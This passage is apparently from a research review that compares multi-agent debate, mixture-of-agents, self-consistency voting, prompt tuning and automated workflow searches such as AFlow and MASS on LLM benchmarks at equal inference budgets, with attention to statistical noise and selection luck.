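Wunderlich and colleagues varied each method's inference budget and looked for the best accuracy at each level. Their main model was Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. This model does not reason at length unless prompted. They tested it on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.7 and checked some of the results on BBH.

Besides debate and self-consistency, they tested mixture-of-agents. In its first layer, several calls (the proposers) answer the question separately. In each middle layer, the proposers read all the answers from the previous layer and write improved ones. A single call in the last layer writes the final answer. In this test, all the calls used the same model.

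| Method | Best setting | Model calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | one answer | 1 | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 answers | 10 | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 8 | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4% |

Self-consistency levelled off at around 10 answers, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest well-balanced setting. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency for budgets up to about three times that of a single chain of thought. Self-refinement did worse than a single chain despite using more compute.

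Debate's lead of 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents' lead of 2.7 are small for a test of 1,000 questions. If the correctness of two methods has a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so debate's lead is less than one standard error and mixture-of-agents' is about two. Both methods also had more chances to get a lucky score, because debate was tried with 12 settings and mixture-of-agents with 15, but voting with only a few vote counts. If all settings of a method were equally good, picking the best would inflate debate's lead over the best of four vote counts by about 0.6 points and mixture-of-agents' by about 0.7. Neighbouring settings of mixture-of-agents also did well, which makes its lead more convincing than debate's.

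The budget is based on estimated running time, which Wunderlich and colleagues calculated from the processing speed and memory bandwidth of eight GPUs. A GPU can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but must generate the response one token at a time. By their formulas, an output token takes the 70B model about 12.5 times as long as an input token. Groups process many input tokens, so they appear to use less compute by this measure than by a token count.

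Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent samples that use as many tokens as one debate. With K agents and T rounds, it is

$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r,$$

where r is the response's share of the tokens in one prompt and response. The first term counts the calls and the second the answers that agents read from one another. Suppose a question takes 250 tokens and each response 400, so r = 0.615. The table applies the formula to the best debate and the same reasoning to mixture-of-agents.

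| Design | Calls | Equal to this many samples, by tokens | By estimated running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, 4 agents, 2 rounds | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| Mixture-of-agents, 5 proposers, 4 layers | 16 | 50 | 20 |

Mixture-of-agents used far more tokens than self-consistency with ten votes. Matching the token budgets would probably not have changed the result, because self-consistency's accuracy had already stopped rising with more votes. For this model and benchmark, giving the model other answers as input seems to have raised accuracy beyond what additional votes could reach.

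Changing the model mattered more than either. Llama 3.1 8B scored below 53% in every design, including some that took longer to run than generating a single answer with the 70B model, which scored 64.3%.

### Why the results conflict

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a controlled test of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, this time counting every input and output token. Debate among five agents over three rounds used 19,571 tokens, the same number as 22 samples, and scored 1.5 points below the estimated accuracy of voting with that many tokens. The 95% interval runs from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above, so debate could have a small advantage. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting, with an interval that excludes zero.

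| | Tran and Kiela | Wunderlich and colleagues | Sajjadi Mohammadabadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Questions that combine several facts | Multiple choice, some BBH | Multiple choice |
| Models | Four reasoning models | Llama 3.1 70B, some 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Baseline | One chain | Voting | Voting |
| What is equal | Cap on thinking tokens | Estimated running time | Input and output tokens |
| Debate against baseline | −0.7 points at a cap of 5,000 | +1.3 | −1.5 |
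| Mixture-of-agents | not run | +2.7 | −7.2 |

The three results for debate are compatible with no difference. The results for mixture-of-agents do conflict, and model strength is one plausible cause. Combining answers requires a model that can distinguish good answers from bad ones, which the 8B model often seemed unable to do. All five debaters agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. When Wunderlich and colleagues replaced the 70B proposers with 8B ones but kept the 70B model for the last call, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 52.9%.

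The kind of model also affects how well one chain can use a larger budget. A reasoning model can generate several hundred more tokens before it answers. An ordinary model tends to finish early, so any extra budget has to go into more calls. In *PACE*, for example, a prompt asking for more thinking made Llama 3.1 8B write slightly less.

The comparison also depends on the task. The prompts that Tran and Kiela published contain no source documents, so their models had to recall most of the facts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, both designs failed on 714 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions, and the right answer almost never appeared in the reasoning. Multiple-choice questions, by contrast, list the right answer, so a later model call can recognise it.

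*Think More or Read More?* (2026) compares debate with each baseline separately, giving every method the same number of output tokens and not counting input tokens. Debate beat one agent with a long chain of thought, contrary to Tran and Kiela, but self-consistency did at least as well as debate. Beating a single chain is therefore weak evidence for a multi-agent design unless the design also beats self-consistency.

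However, voting is not always the stronger baseline. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of clinical prediction with Llama 3.1 70B, self-consistency used about 19,000 tokens per patient note and barely improved on a single agent that used 1,900. The paper attributes this to the lack of variety among answers drawn from one prompt. Several multi-agent methods gained more at 17,000 to 20,000 tokens. A separate majority-voting method reached an F1 score of 85.84 with 6,300 tokens, compared with 87.50 for the best system at 15,500. Voting may therefore provide most of the benefit without discussion between agents, if the votes differ enough.

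### Five debate methods on nine benchmarks

The broadest test of debate is *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which covers five methods, nine benchmarks and four models. The methods differ in how they organise the discussion. In AgentVerse, for example, one call selects the kinds of expert the question needs, and then a solver and three critics debate the question. Each method used about six calls per question.

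Debate beat a single chain of thought in fewer than 20% of the comparisons, although it used several times as much compute. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who extracted the scores, it beat self-consistency in 19% of the 140 cases where the two can be compared and trailed by 7.3 points on average. A few very low scores for AgentVerse with Llama 3.1 8B make the average gap larger than the typical one. The budgets were not exactly equal, but extra compute would not explain a lower score.

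Debate improved when its agents ran on different models rather than copies of one model. It should be compared with a vote over answers from the same mix of models, because mixing models can also raise the highest accuracy that voting can reach (see the section on voting). The models also need to be similar in strength. In experiments by Wunderlich and colleagues, a mixture-of-agents scored 70.1% with three 70B proposers and 67.5% with three 70B and two 8B proposers.

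### What this means for searched workflows

These experiments bear on searched workflows only indirectly. A debate is a fixed design, whereas a search can test debate on the validation questions and switch to a vote if debate scores badly. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that the AFlow workflow for GPQA-Diamond was itself a vote. The poor results for debate suggest that a search's gains are unlikely to come from adding discussion, at least with weak models and no tools, but they don't show that a search must fail.

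Equal budgets also don't remove the luck of keeping the best of many candidates. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a choice among 20 designs, as many as AFlow tries, none of which had a real advantage. When the analysis ignored the search, 24.6% of the simulations showed a false gain. A nested procedure, which separates choosing a design from testing it, reduced this to 2.0%.

No published study appears to give a searched workflow and self-consistency exactly the same inference budget on the same executor model. Three come close in different ways:

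- Yuan and colleagues report nearly equal average costs for FlowBank and five votes, but some of FlowBank's workflows can run code.
- *Multi-Agent Design* (2025), which searches over prompts and arrangements of agents, uses baselines with comparable numbers of calls. Its debate makes 10 and its Self-Refine up to 11. Calls are only a loose measure, though.
- *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) matches the budget separately for every task. Its system, InFlowOP, improves a multi-agent workflow while it runs, without access to correct answers. With the same number of turns, it gained between 7.15% and 11.97% over a single agent with five models, including GPT-5-mini.

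The InFlowOP result is the strongest evidence so far that automatic optimisation can improve results beyond what a larger budget alone achieves. But its baseline is a single agent with more turns, not self-consistency's majority vote, and Tran and Kiela's experiments show that an agent may leave much of its budget unused.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that an AFlow workflow for MATH, run with GPT-4o-mini, used 10,793 input and 5,361 output tokens per question. It cost $2.34 for the test set, or about $0.0048 for each of the roughly 490 questions. At FlowBank's price of $0.00053 per chain of thought, a self-consistency baseline with the same budget could take about nine samples per question.

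On HumanEval, the workflow from the rerun cost $0.198, almost four times the $0.0513 reported in the original paper and slightly more than five-vote self-consistency cost in that paper. AFlow's cost advantage may therefore depend on which workflow a search finds. Testing nine votes on MATH, at a temperature above zero and with the same Python tool, would cost only a few dollars.

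## What tuning the prompt or engineering by hand achieves

A workflow search rewrites prompts as well as adding model calls, and a plain chain-of-thought baseline could also use a rewritten prompt. In one comparison over eight tasks, tuning a single agent's prompt helped about as much as voting over nine answers, and nearly as much as using a workflow from Meta Agent Search. Hand-built workflows have a clear advantage over a tuned prompt mainly when they can use tools that the model with the tuned prompt lacks.

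### Tuning prompts before arranging calls

*Multi-Agent Design* presents a system called MASS, which treats the wording of prompts and the arrangement of calls as separate things to optimize. The same model writes the prompts and answers the questions, so a stronger model's advice cannot explain the gains. The search has three stages:

1. Tune the prompt of a single chain-of-thought agent. Then tune a minimal version of each building block, such as a vote over three answers, a critic with one revision, a small debate or, for coding tasks, a step that runs the program.
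2. Sample ten workflows of at most ten agents from combinations of these blocks, and keep the one with the best validation score.
3. Tune all the prompts of that workflow together.

Stage 2 gives more weight to blocks that did better in stage 1. A block that scores 5% higher than the tuned single agent gets about 2.7 times the weight of one that matches it. The prompts come from MIPRO, an optimizer that tries up to ten instructions for each agent and adds up to three worked examples taken from the model's own correct answers.

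The next table shows the average score with Gemini 1.5 Pro at each stage. The eight tasks are MATH, DROP, three sets of questions about long documents and three coding benchmarks. The averages come from the individual task scores and differ from the paper's printed averages by up to half a point.

| Stage | MATH | DROP | MBPP | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned single agent | 62.3 | 71.7 | 68.8 | 63.5 |
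| Tuned single agent | 79.3 | 77.5 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| Best tuned building block | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 74.2 |
| Best workflow | 83.0 | 86.8 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| Best workflow, prompts tuned together | 84.7 | 90.5 | 86.5 | 78.8 |

Tuning a single agent's prompt added 4.5 points on average and 17 on MATH. The largest average gain, 6.2 points, came from moving to the best tuned building block. *Multi-Agent Design* presents this gain as a benefit of tuning the agents inside a block, but the blocks also add model calls and, on coding tasks, feedback from tests. The three coding benchmarks account for just over half of the 6.2 points. Tuning the single agent's prompt had lowered the score on two of them, MBPP and HumanEval, so the gains there more likely came from running code than from better wording.

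In the main comparison, chain-of-thought averaged 65.3, self-consistency with nine answers 68.2, Meta Agent Search 69.7, debate 70.3 and MASS 78.8. The simple baselines use the untuned prompts from the Meta Agent Search paper, so MASS's 10.6-point lead over self-consistency reflects the combined effect of better prompts, worked examples, tools and structure. A single agent with a tuned prompt scored 68.0, about the same as self-consistency with nine answers and the untuned prompt.

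### Self-consistency with a tuned prompt

The final MASS design is a vote over nine parallel answers for MATH and five for DROP, although debate and criticism were also available to the search. These results provide a direct comparison between self-consistency with an optimized prompt and other designs.

| Method, with Gemini 1.5 Pro | MATH | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, nine votes, untuned prompt | 77.3 | 74.1 |
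| Debate, untuned prompts | 78.7 | 71.8 |
| Meta Agent Search | 80.0 | 73.0 |
| AFlow, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as optimizer model | 76.0 | 88.9 |
| Voting with a tuned prompt | 84.7 | 90.5 |

Tuned voting scored highest on both MATH and DROP. On MATH, the number of votes is the same in the first and last rows, so the 7.3-point difference comes from the prompt and its examples. The 4.7-point lead over Meta Agent Search is less certain, because the MATH test set has only 100 problems and the lead is about one standard error. On DROP, AFlow scores close to tuned voting and far above everything else. *Multi-Agent Design* attributes AFlow's strength partly to its error logs, which help it correct formatting mistakes.

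The same paper plots accuracy on MATH against total tokens. Tuning the prompt raised accuracy more per token than adding votes or rounds of criticism or debate with untuned prompts. Voting with the tuned prompt kept improving accuracy after voting with an untuned prompt had levelled off. This is the closest published work to a comparison of tuned self-consistency with multi-agent designs at equal tokens, but it covers only one benchmark, and the multi-agent designs used untuned prompts.

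Token costs also depend on what tuning adds to the prompt. With Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, the MASS design scored 81.0% for $0.0014 per question, and voting over nine answers from an untuned prompt scored 69.3% for $0.0010. Both used almost the same number of output tokens, but MASS used 6,645 input tokens and voting only 1,538. Worked examples probably account for much of that difference, and they seem to be worth the money. MASS scored 73.3% with an optimizer that only rewrites instructions, 78.2% with one that selects examples and 81.0% with MIPRO, which does both. For the same money as MASS, the untuned baseline could have used 12 votes instead of nine, too few to close the 12-point gap if its accuracy had already levelled off.

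Some of the gain from tuning comes from repairing prompts that don't suit the model. When the experiment was repeated on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the templates used for Gemini, debate scored 0% on MBPP, and self-consistency scored 25.7 on HotpotQA, compared with 67.0 for MASS. With Claude, MASS led self-consistency by an average of 9.6 points across six tasks, but by only 3.2 without HotpotQA. A person who looked at a few failed answers could have fixed faults this large.

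### What prompt optimizers achieve with one call

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present an optimizer that searches over prompts in much the same way as AFlow searches over workflows, but leaves the program around the prompts unchanged:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates. Prompts that have the best score on many individual validation questions are more likely to be chosen, even if their average is not the highest.
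2. Run it on a small batch of training questions, and collect the answers, scores and any feedback in words, such as a compiler error.
3. Have a language model read all this and rewrite the prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, score it on the validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 49.3% to 59.3%, equivalent to three of the 30 problems, and on LiveBench-Math, another mathematics benchmark, from 58.2% to 64.1%. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, it gained 4.7 points on AIME and 3.3 on LiveBench-Math. The programs used for both benchmarks appear to contain only one prompt each, because a variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different parts of a program got exactly the same scores. Tuning can also reduce accuracy. An improved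 version of MIPRO lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME score from 27.3% to 20.0%.

Prompt tuning can help reasoning models too. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% on 250 test problems from MATH-500. A manually engineered prompt gained 2.0 points, which is within the noise. GEPA's prompt tells the model to output only the boxed answer once it has finished reasoning, and responses came 30% faster. Part of the accuracy gain may have come from shorter output preventing failed calls, which the study scores as zero. Failed calls are easy to mistake for bad answers. During the experiments for *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a default limit on open files made model calls fail, and the prompt-optimization software counted them as wrong.

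*Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) later reduced the search from GEPA's 30 full passes over the validation set to 20, with reported gains of up to 11.22 points over the starting program. A hand-written instruction is sometimes enough. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a single agent did about as well as debate or better, at lower cost, when given a higher token limit and a prompt to work carefully, try several approaches and verify its work. But the same prompt lowered Ministral's score on GSM-Hard from 24.7% to 18.7%, so even a sensible instruction should be tested on validation data with each model.

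Tuning one prompt does not always make up for having only one answer. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) applied GEPA to a single agent and to four kinds of multi-agent system on nine tasks.

| Design | Default prompts | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.9 | 54.1 |
| Independent agents with a majority vote | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| Chain of agents | 58.4 | 58.9 |
| Coordinator with workers | 56.2 | 57.8 |
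| Agents that exchange answers once, then combine them | 59.0 | 61.3 |

The tuned single agent still scored 4.2 points below the untuned vote, which made several times as many calls, but in MASS a tuned agent and an untuned vote were level. A weak single-agent baseline may partly explain the difference. On MATH, the single agent scored 49% and the vote 76%, a gap of 27 points. The groups seem to have had four agents, and four independent votes can add at most 26 points on average, even if no two wrong answers match. The single agent therefore probably also had a worse prompt or worse answer extraction.

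Tuning the voters' prompts lowered their MATH score from 76% to 60%. GEPA adjusted each agent separately, which is harder than tuning one prompt and sampling from it several times. On HotpotQA, the tuned single agent scored 39%, while the voters scored 26% with their own tuned prompts. Bai and Shi do not report a simple baseline in which all the voters use the single agent's prompt. Many of the smaller differences are noise, because some test sets have only 30 or 50 questions.

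### Prompts from a stronger model

When a strong optimizer model designs workflows for a weaker executor model, part of the gain may come from the advice the optimizer writes into the prompts. To control for this, the optimizer could write a plain chain-of-thought prompt for the executor. It would see the same error logs, make the same number of attempts and select a prompt using the same validation questions as in the workflow search. The executor would then use the selected prompt with and without self-consistency. None of the workflow studies discussed here reports this full control. The OPRO baseline in the Meta Agent Search experiments is close, since it rewrites a single instruction, but it does not add self-consistency voting.

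Indirect evidence suggests that repeated trials contribute more than a strong helper model. MASS gained 4.5 points from a tuned prompt without using a stronger model, and AFlow kept most of its lead in the FlowBank experiments when a small Qwen model replaced GPT-4o as the optimizer. Agrawal and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 Mini prompts that GEPA had developed entirely with the weaker Qwen3-8B. These prompts raised its average on six benchmarks by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

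The gain varies by task, however. HotpotQA accounts for half of the 9.0 points, and its program includes document searches. On AIME and LiveBench-Math, Qwen's prompts gained 3.3 and 1.1 points, while GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts gained 10.0 and 5.9. A better prompt writer may matter more in mathematics, or prompts may work best with the model they were developed for.

### Six weeks of engineering

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, asked what people can build without an automatic search. A group of mostly current and future master's students spent about six weeks trying out prompts, tools and workflows on validation data, with each member working on one to three benchmarks. The workflows are ordinary Python functions. Some steps run code, and others are "pseudo-tools", which are called like ordinary functions but prompt a language model with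 only the information needed for one subtask.

Every method used DeepSeek-V3.1. The ReAct agent had the same tools and pseudo-tools as the fixed workflow but chose each step as it went. The tuned prompt normally used one model call, sometimes with a second to extract the answer. The last two columns divide the tasks by whether the hand-built workflow had any real Python tools, not just pseudo-tools.

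| Method | All 19 tasks | Cost per 100 questions | 12 tasks without Python tools | 7 tasks with Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 64% | $0.70 | 60% | 70% |
| ReAct agent | 56% | $1.66 | 56% | 56% |
| Tuned prompt | 56% | $0.48 | 62% | 45% |
| Default prompt | 47% | $0.44 | 55% | 33% |

The fixed workflows' overall lead of 8 points over the tuned prompts comes entirely from the tasks with Python tools. Two of these tasks require access to medical records or a shop's order system, so prompts alone could hardly succeed and scored 0% and 11%. On the other 12 tasks, the tuned prompts scored about 2 points higher and cost roughly 40% less. The 2-point gap is close to a tie because most of the test sets have about 100 questions.

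The better method also varied between those 12 tasks. Fixed workflows led by 22 points on murder mysteries and 21 on tracking objects through a story, both of which involve long texts. The tuned prompts led by 35 points on questions about a small table of penguins and 33 on recognising geometric shapes. Dividing up a problem can evidently lose information that the model would have used if it had handled the whole problem in one call.

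Many of the successful prompts describe a workflow. Kumar and colleagues report that the tuned prompts average 56% when they suggest a procedure to follow and 50% when they don't. On medical calculations with a given formula, suggesting a procedure raised accuracy from 33% to 86%, slightly above the fixed workflow's 81%. The hand-designed workflow for the finance task was not compared with a prompt of this kind.

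The ReAct agent cost more than twice as much as the fixed workflow and scored 8 points lower, partly because its tool calls often failed. A ReAct agent is therefore a weak substitute for a simple baseline, and a searched workflow that outperforms one may still score below a tuned prompt. The study has no self-consistency baseline, and it is unclear whether the engineers spent as much time on the prompts as on the workflows.

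Kumar and colleagues then automated the work on eight of the tasks, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the optimizer model. The best version averaged 76%, compared with 55% for the hand-built workflows. Much of this gain is unrelated to how a workflow arranges its model calls. On trip planning, for example, accuracy rose from 21% to 100% because Gemini, the stronger model, had written a Python program that reads the constraints and searches for a valid route. The program solves the whole class of problems without the executor model, so the running cost fell to zero.

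No such shortcuts turned up on the three story-based reasoning tasks, where the hand-built workflows averaged 62% and versions of the main search averaged between 67% and 73%. Luck inflates the search's figures, because they come from the round that scored best on the evaluation questions. A second learning method, for which the paper mentions no such selection, averaged 64% with the same hand-built tools.

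### One model in one conversation

When all the agents in a workflow use the same model, they may not need to be separate. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* tests this by running the workflow as one conversation. At each step, the program adds the next agent's instructions, and the model replies with access to the whole conversation so far. The model can also reuse its stored computations for the earlier text instead of processing it again.

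The paper proves that the two arrangements give the same distribution of outputs if the tools are deterministic, the choice of the next step depends only on visible text, and the model samples the same way in both. The proof also assumes that each agent sees the full history. Real workflows often hide earlier steps, for instance to get several independent answers, whereas in a single conversation the model can read its first attempt while making the second.

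The experiments cover AFlow and a new search called OneFlow. In OneFlow, one copy of Claude 4 Sonnet proposes a change to the workflow and another revises the proposal to make it cheaper. The search maximizes a weighted difference between accuracy and cost. It tends to find workflows with fewer agents and longer prompts. GPT-4o-mini runs the workflows.

| Method | Average score on six benchmarks | Total cost of the six test sets |
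|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 75.3 | not reported |
| Self-consistency, N = 5 | 73.1 | $4.92 |
| AFlow, separate calls | 78.9 | $6.28 |
| AFlow, one conversation | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow, separate calls | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow, one conversation | 79.4 | $1.71 |

Running each workflow in a single conversation reproduced OneFlow's results and came within 1.2 points of AFlow's overall. The largest loss was on HotpotQA, where AFlow fell from 72.1 to 68.4, perhaps because the context for later steps included material that the original workflow had left out. The single conversation still follows the workflow's steps and prompts, so the result suggests that separate agents are unnecessary, but not that the steps are.

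The cost savings are partly hypothetical because, for GPT-4o-mini, the paper counts each message once, as if rereading the conversation were free. The paper also measured running times on HumanEval with Qwen-3 8B and found little change. AFlow's average time per problem went from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds, and OneFlow's went from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds.

The self-consistency baseline again looks faulty. It scored 37.7% on MATH, compared with 50.9% for a single chain of thought. The two scores should have been close, because at temperature 0 the five answers should have been nearly identical. OneFlow in one conversation averages 3.0 points more than each benchmark's best score from a direct call, chain-of-thought or self-consistency. The lead is 8.1 points on MBPP, where AFlow's operators include test feedback, and averages 2.0 points on the other five benchmarks.

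OneFlow's HotpotQA result may come close to the missing control for advice from a stronger model. Its workflow scored 73.5 and cost $0.278 whether run as separate calls or as one conversation, as it would if it made only one model call. The cost is also close to the $0.24 expected for one call, which is a fifth of the cost of five votes. If so, a single prompt written by Claude 4 Sonnet scored 2.3 points higher than the standard chain-of-thought prompt, and 1.4 points higher than AFlow's workflow at less than a fifth of the workflow's cost.

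Workflows that mix different models cannot share stored computations in this way, but they could gain from the models' different strengths. In a pilot test, AFlow designed workflows that used both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These workflows averaged 79.5, about the same as OneFlow with GPT-4o-mini in one conversation and slightly below OneFlow with Claude 3.5 Haiku alone (80.4).

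## Whether the search learns, what it finds and when it pays

A search that keeps the best of 30 workflows can improve on its starting point even if no round benefits from earlier ones. A high final score is therefore weak evidence that the rounds build on each other. In the tests so far, Meta Agent Search gained little or nothing from reading its earlier designs. Many of the workflows that searches return are voting schemes or new combinations of known methods. These rarely recover the cost of the search when one model call already answers most questions correctly.

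### What the optimizer model gains from earlier designs

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, reran Meta Agent Search with three versions of the optimizer model's prompt:

- The full archive contains every earlier design, as in the original method.
- The initial library contains only the seven hand-built methods that start the archive, so no information passes from one round to the next.
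- The best seven contains the seven highest-scoring designs so far, whether hand-built or searched.

The rest of the set-up closely followed the original, but the test sets were smaller, with 200 questions each (160 for GPQA). El and colleagues ran every search three times and chose each winner by its validation score.

| Benchmark | Best hand-built method | Full archive | Initial library | Best seven |
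|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

On average, the optimizer model did worse with its full archive than with only the initial library, which contained none of its own earlier work. Nearly three quarters of that difference comes from MGSM, where the gap was 10.6 points. The gap on the other three benchmarks averaged 1.3 points. The MGSM scores varied a lot between runs, with what appear to be standard deviations of 4.8 points for the full archive and 7.6 for the initial library. With three runs each, the MGSM gap is about two standard errors, so it is safer to conclude that the full archive did not help than that it did harm.

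El and colleagues conclude that showing the best seven designs improves the search further. The validation scores support this, as the 15 best workflows of each search averaged 53.1 with this version and 51.2 with the initial library. But on the test questions, the winners scored 0.7 points lower than those from the initial library. Showing the best seven beat showing the full archive on MGSM by 12.3 points, or about four standard errors, so showing a few good examples seems better than showing every design.

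Broken code may partly explain the full archive's poor results. On GPQA, the 15 best workflows from each full-archive search averaged 20.7% on the validation questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so some of these workflows must have crashed or returned unusable answers. The spread between runs was 13.2 points, so a single search that mostly failed could have produced the low average. A longer prompt might make such failures more likely, but three runs are too few to tell.

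The version with the initial library is hardly a search. It generates 30 designs from the same prompt, which could all run at the same time, and keeps the one with the best validation score. It still beat the best hand-built method by 6.9 points on average. Selecting among varied candidates can produce this kind of gain, as calculated in the section on voting. The winners scored 4.1 points higher on validation than on test, which we would also expect from luck in choosing the best of 30.

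The rerun also produced smaller gains than the original experiments. El and colleagues' average score for the best hand-built method is 1.6 points below the one Hu and colleagues published. Their average for the search with the full archive is 7.0 points lower, and their MGSM score for it is 12.2 points lower. The search's lead over the best hand-built method shrinks from 8.7 points to 3.2. Hu and colleagues appear to have published one search per benchmark, so a lucky run could explain part of the difference. If they chose winners by test score outside ARC as well, that would explain a little more.

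### Signs of accumulation

Hu and colleagues describe a search on ARC in which later designs built on earlier ones. In round 3, the optimizer model wrote a workflow that generates several answers, refines them and combines the best. Varied feedback, expert reviewers and simulated human feedback appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, and the winning workflow contains all of them. The optimizer model evidently reuses parts from its archive, but it is unclear whether this raises accuracy, especially since the winning code scrambles its feedback into a set of separate words before using it. El and colleagues did not test ARC.

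A rise in the best score so far would not show that the search learns either, because it can happen without any learning. In the earlier example of 30 equally good workflows, the best score would on average be 4.9 points too high after five rounds and 8.6 points too high after thirty.

Jwalapuram and colleagues instead looked at the scores of individual rounds. When they ran Meta Agent Search on GPQA-Diamond with GPT-5, validation accuracy often peaked early and then fell or levelled off. This is weak evidence against learning, because each score came from only 32 questions and has a standard error of about 7 points, which could hide a slow improvement. The comparison between prompts is more informative because it changes what the optimizer model can learn from.

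### Starting without examples

Hu and colleagues also ran their search from an empty archive, without any hand-built methods to copy.

| Benchmark | Archive starts with hand-built methods | Archive starts empty |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 34.6 | 32.7 |
| Average | 59.3 | 60.7 |

They suggest that starting from nothing helped on MGSM because the optimizer model explored a wider range of reasoning strategies. Chance could account for some of the gain. If single MGSM searches vary with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, as in the rerun, the difference between two searches has a standard deviation of 6.8 points, and the observed gap is about twice that. The differences on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond are well within the margins of error.

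An empty archive also doesn't remove known designs from the search. The prompt still encourages the optimizer model to draw on academic papers, and GPT-4o's training data presumably included descriptions of chain-of-thought, debate and self-refinement. The experiment therefore shows that the search doesn't need worked examples in code, but not that it would invent these methods by itself.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test of AFlow by removing its ready-made operators. On GSM8K, the search still found a workflow that scored 93.1%, against 93.5% with the operators and 92.7% for a direct call. If the test set had about 1,055 questions, or four fifths of GSM8K's standard test set, each 0.4-point gap is about four questions. GSM8K is too easy for the executor model, so this test can't show what the operators contribute. A better test would have removed the code runner on MATH or the test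 runner on MBPP, the benchmarks where AFlow had its largest leads.

The workflow from this experiment solves the problem three times, with separate prompts for an algebraic approach, a visual one and an estimate, and then makes a fourth call to compare the solutions and choose one. Zhang and colleagues present this as a voting structure that emerged by itself. But AFlow's standard prompt for the optimizer model recommends ensembles, described as generating several answers and then voting or checking the majority. Unless they changed the prompt for this experiment, the optimizer model was following that suggestion.

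AFlow's record of past edits is meant to prevent repeated mistakes, but each workflow has its own record, so a failure on one branch of the tree does not prevent the same mistake on another. In the MATH log, the optimizer model proposed adding solutions by different approaches and choosing among them three times, each time as an edit to a different workflow. All three resulting workflows scored exactly zero, which suggests a crash. The best MATH workflow appeared in round 5, and no later logged round did better. On MBPP, the best workflow came in round 14.

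The AFlow paper has no experiment like the one with the initial library. In such an experiment, the optimizer model would generate 20 workflows independently from the blank template, using the same error logs from that template each time, and the best workflow would be kept. If it performed as well as the one found by the tree search, the logs and the selection would explain the tree search's result.

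### Half of AFlow's workflows were votes

Jwalapuram and colleagues read the code of the 14 final workflows that AFlow produced in their experiments. Seven of them send the same prompt to the model three times, then make another call to pick the most consistent answer. Four of those seven scored below self-consistency with five votes.

The group calls this structure functionally identical to self-consistency. It is closer to the variant in which a model reads all the responses and selects one, and it uses fewer samples. Three votes are usually a little less accurate than five, which could explain the lower scores without any other fault in the workflow. The search could have improved only the prompt in such a workflow.

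How far this finding applies to workflow search depends on the operators the search could use. These searches lacked the operators that run code, which AFlow's original workflows for MATH and MBPP used, and their only ready-made way to combine results was a call that picks the most consistent answer. A search on competition mathematics that arrives at a workflow using a Python program has found a method that goes beyond voting, even though a person supplied the operator that runs the code.

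Even with the restriction, AFlow's optimizer model could have used free prompts to write a critic, a reviser or a division into subtasks, and its instructions suggest reviewing and revising as well as voting. In half the cases, none of these beat a plain three-way vote on the validation questions. This agrees with the equal-budget experiments, in which discussion between calls seldom added much for models without tools.

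Evidence about Meta Agent Search supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Jwalapuram and colleagues sorted its GPQA-Diamond designs by the patterns they contain, such as voting, aggregation or a verifier. Designs with voting averaged 82.19% on validation, 1.34 points above the average for all designs, while more specialised coordination made almost no difference. The 1.34-point difference is less than half a question on the 32-question validation set. Averaging over many designs reduces the noise, but designs with voting may also have differed in other ways.

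### Roles that do little work

A workflow can look more specialised than it is. In the code that Hu and colleagues print for their Multi-Step Peer Review Agent, the instructions for answering and revising match those of the hand-built Self-Refine method word for word, so the new parts are the job titles and the number of reviewers.

Another printed workflow, the Divide and Conquer Agent, works as follows:

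1. One call splits the question into smaller problems, one per line.
2. The program gives these to a physics expert, a chemistry expert, a biology expert and a general expert in turn.
3. A final call reads the original question and the partial solutions and writes the answer.

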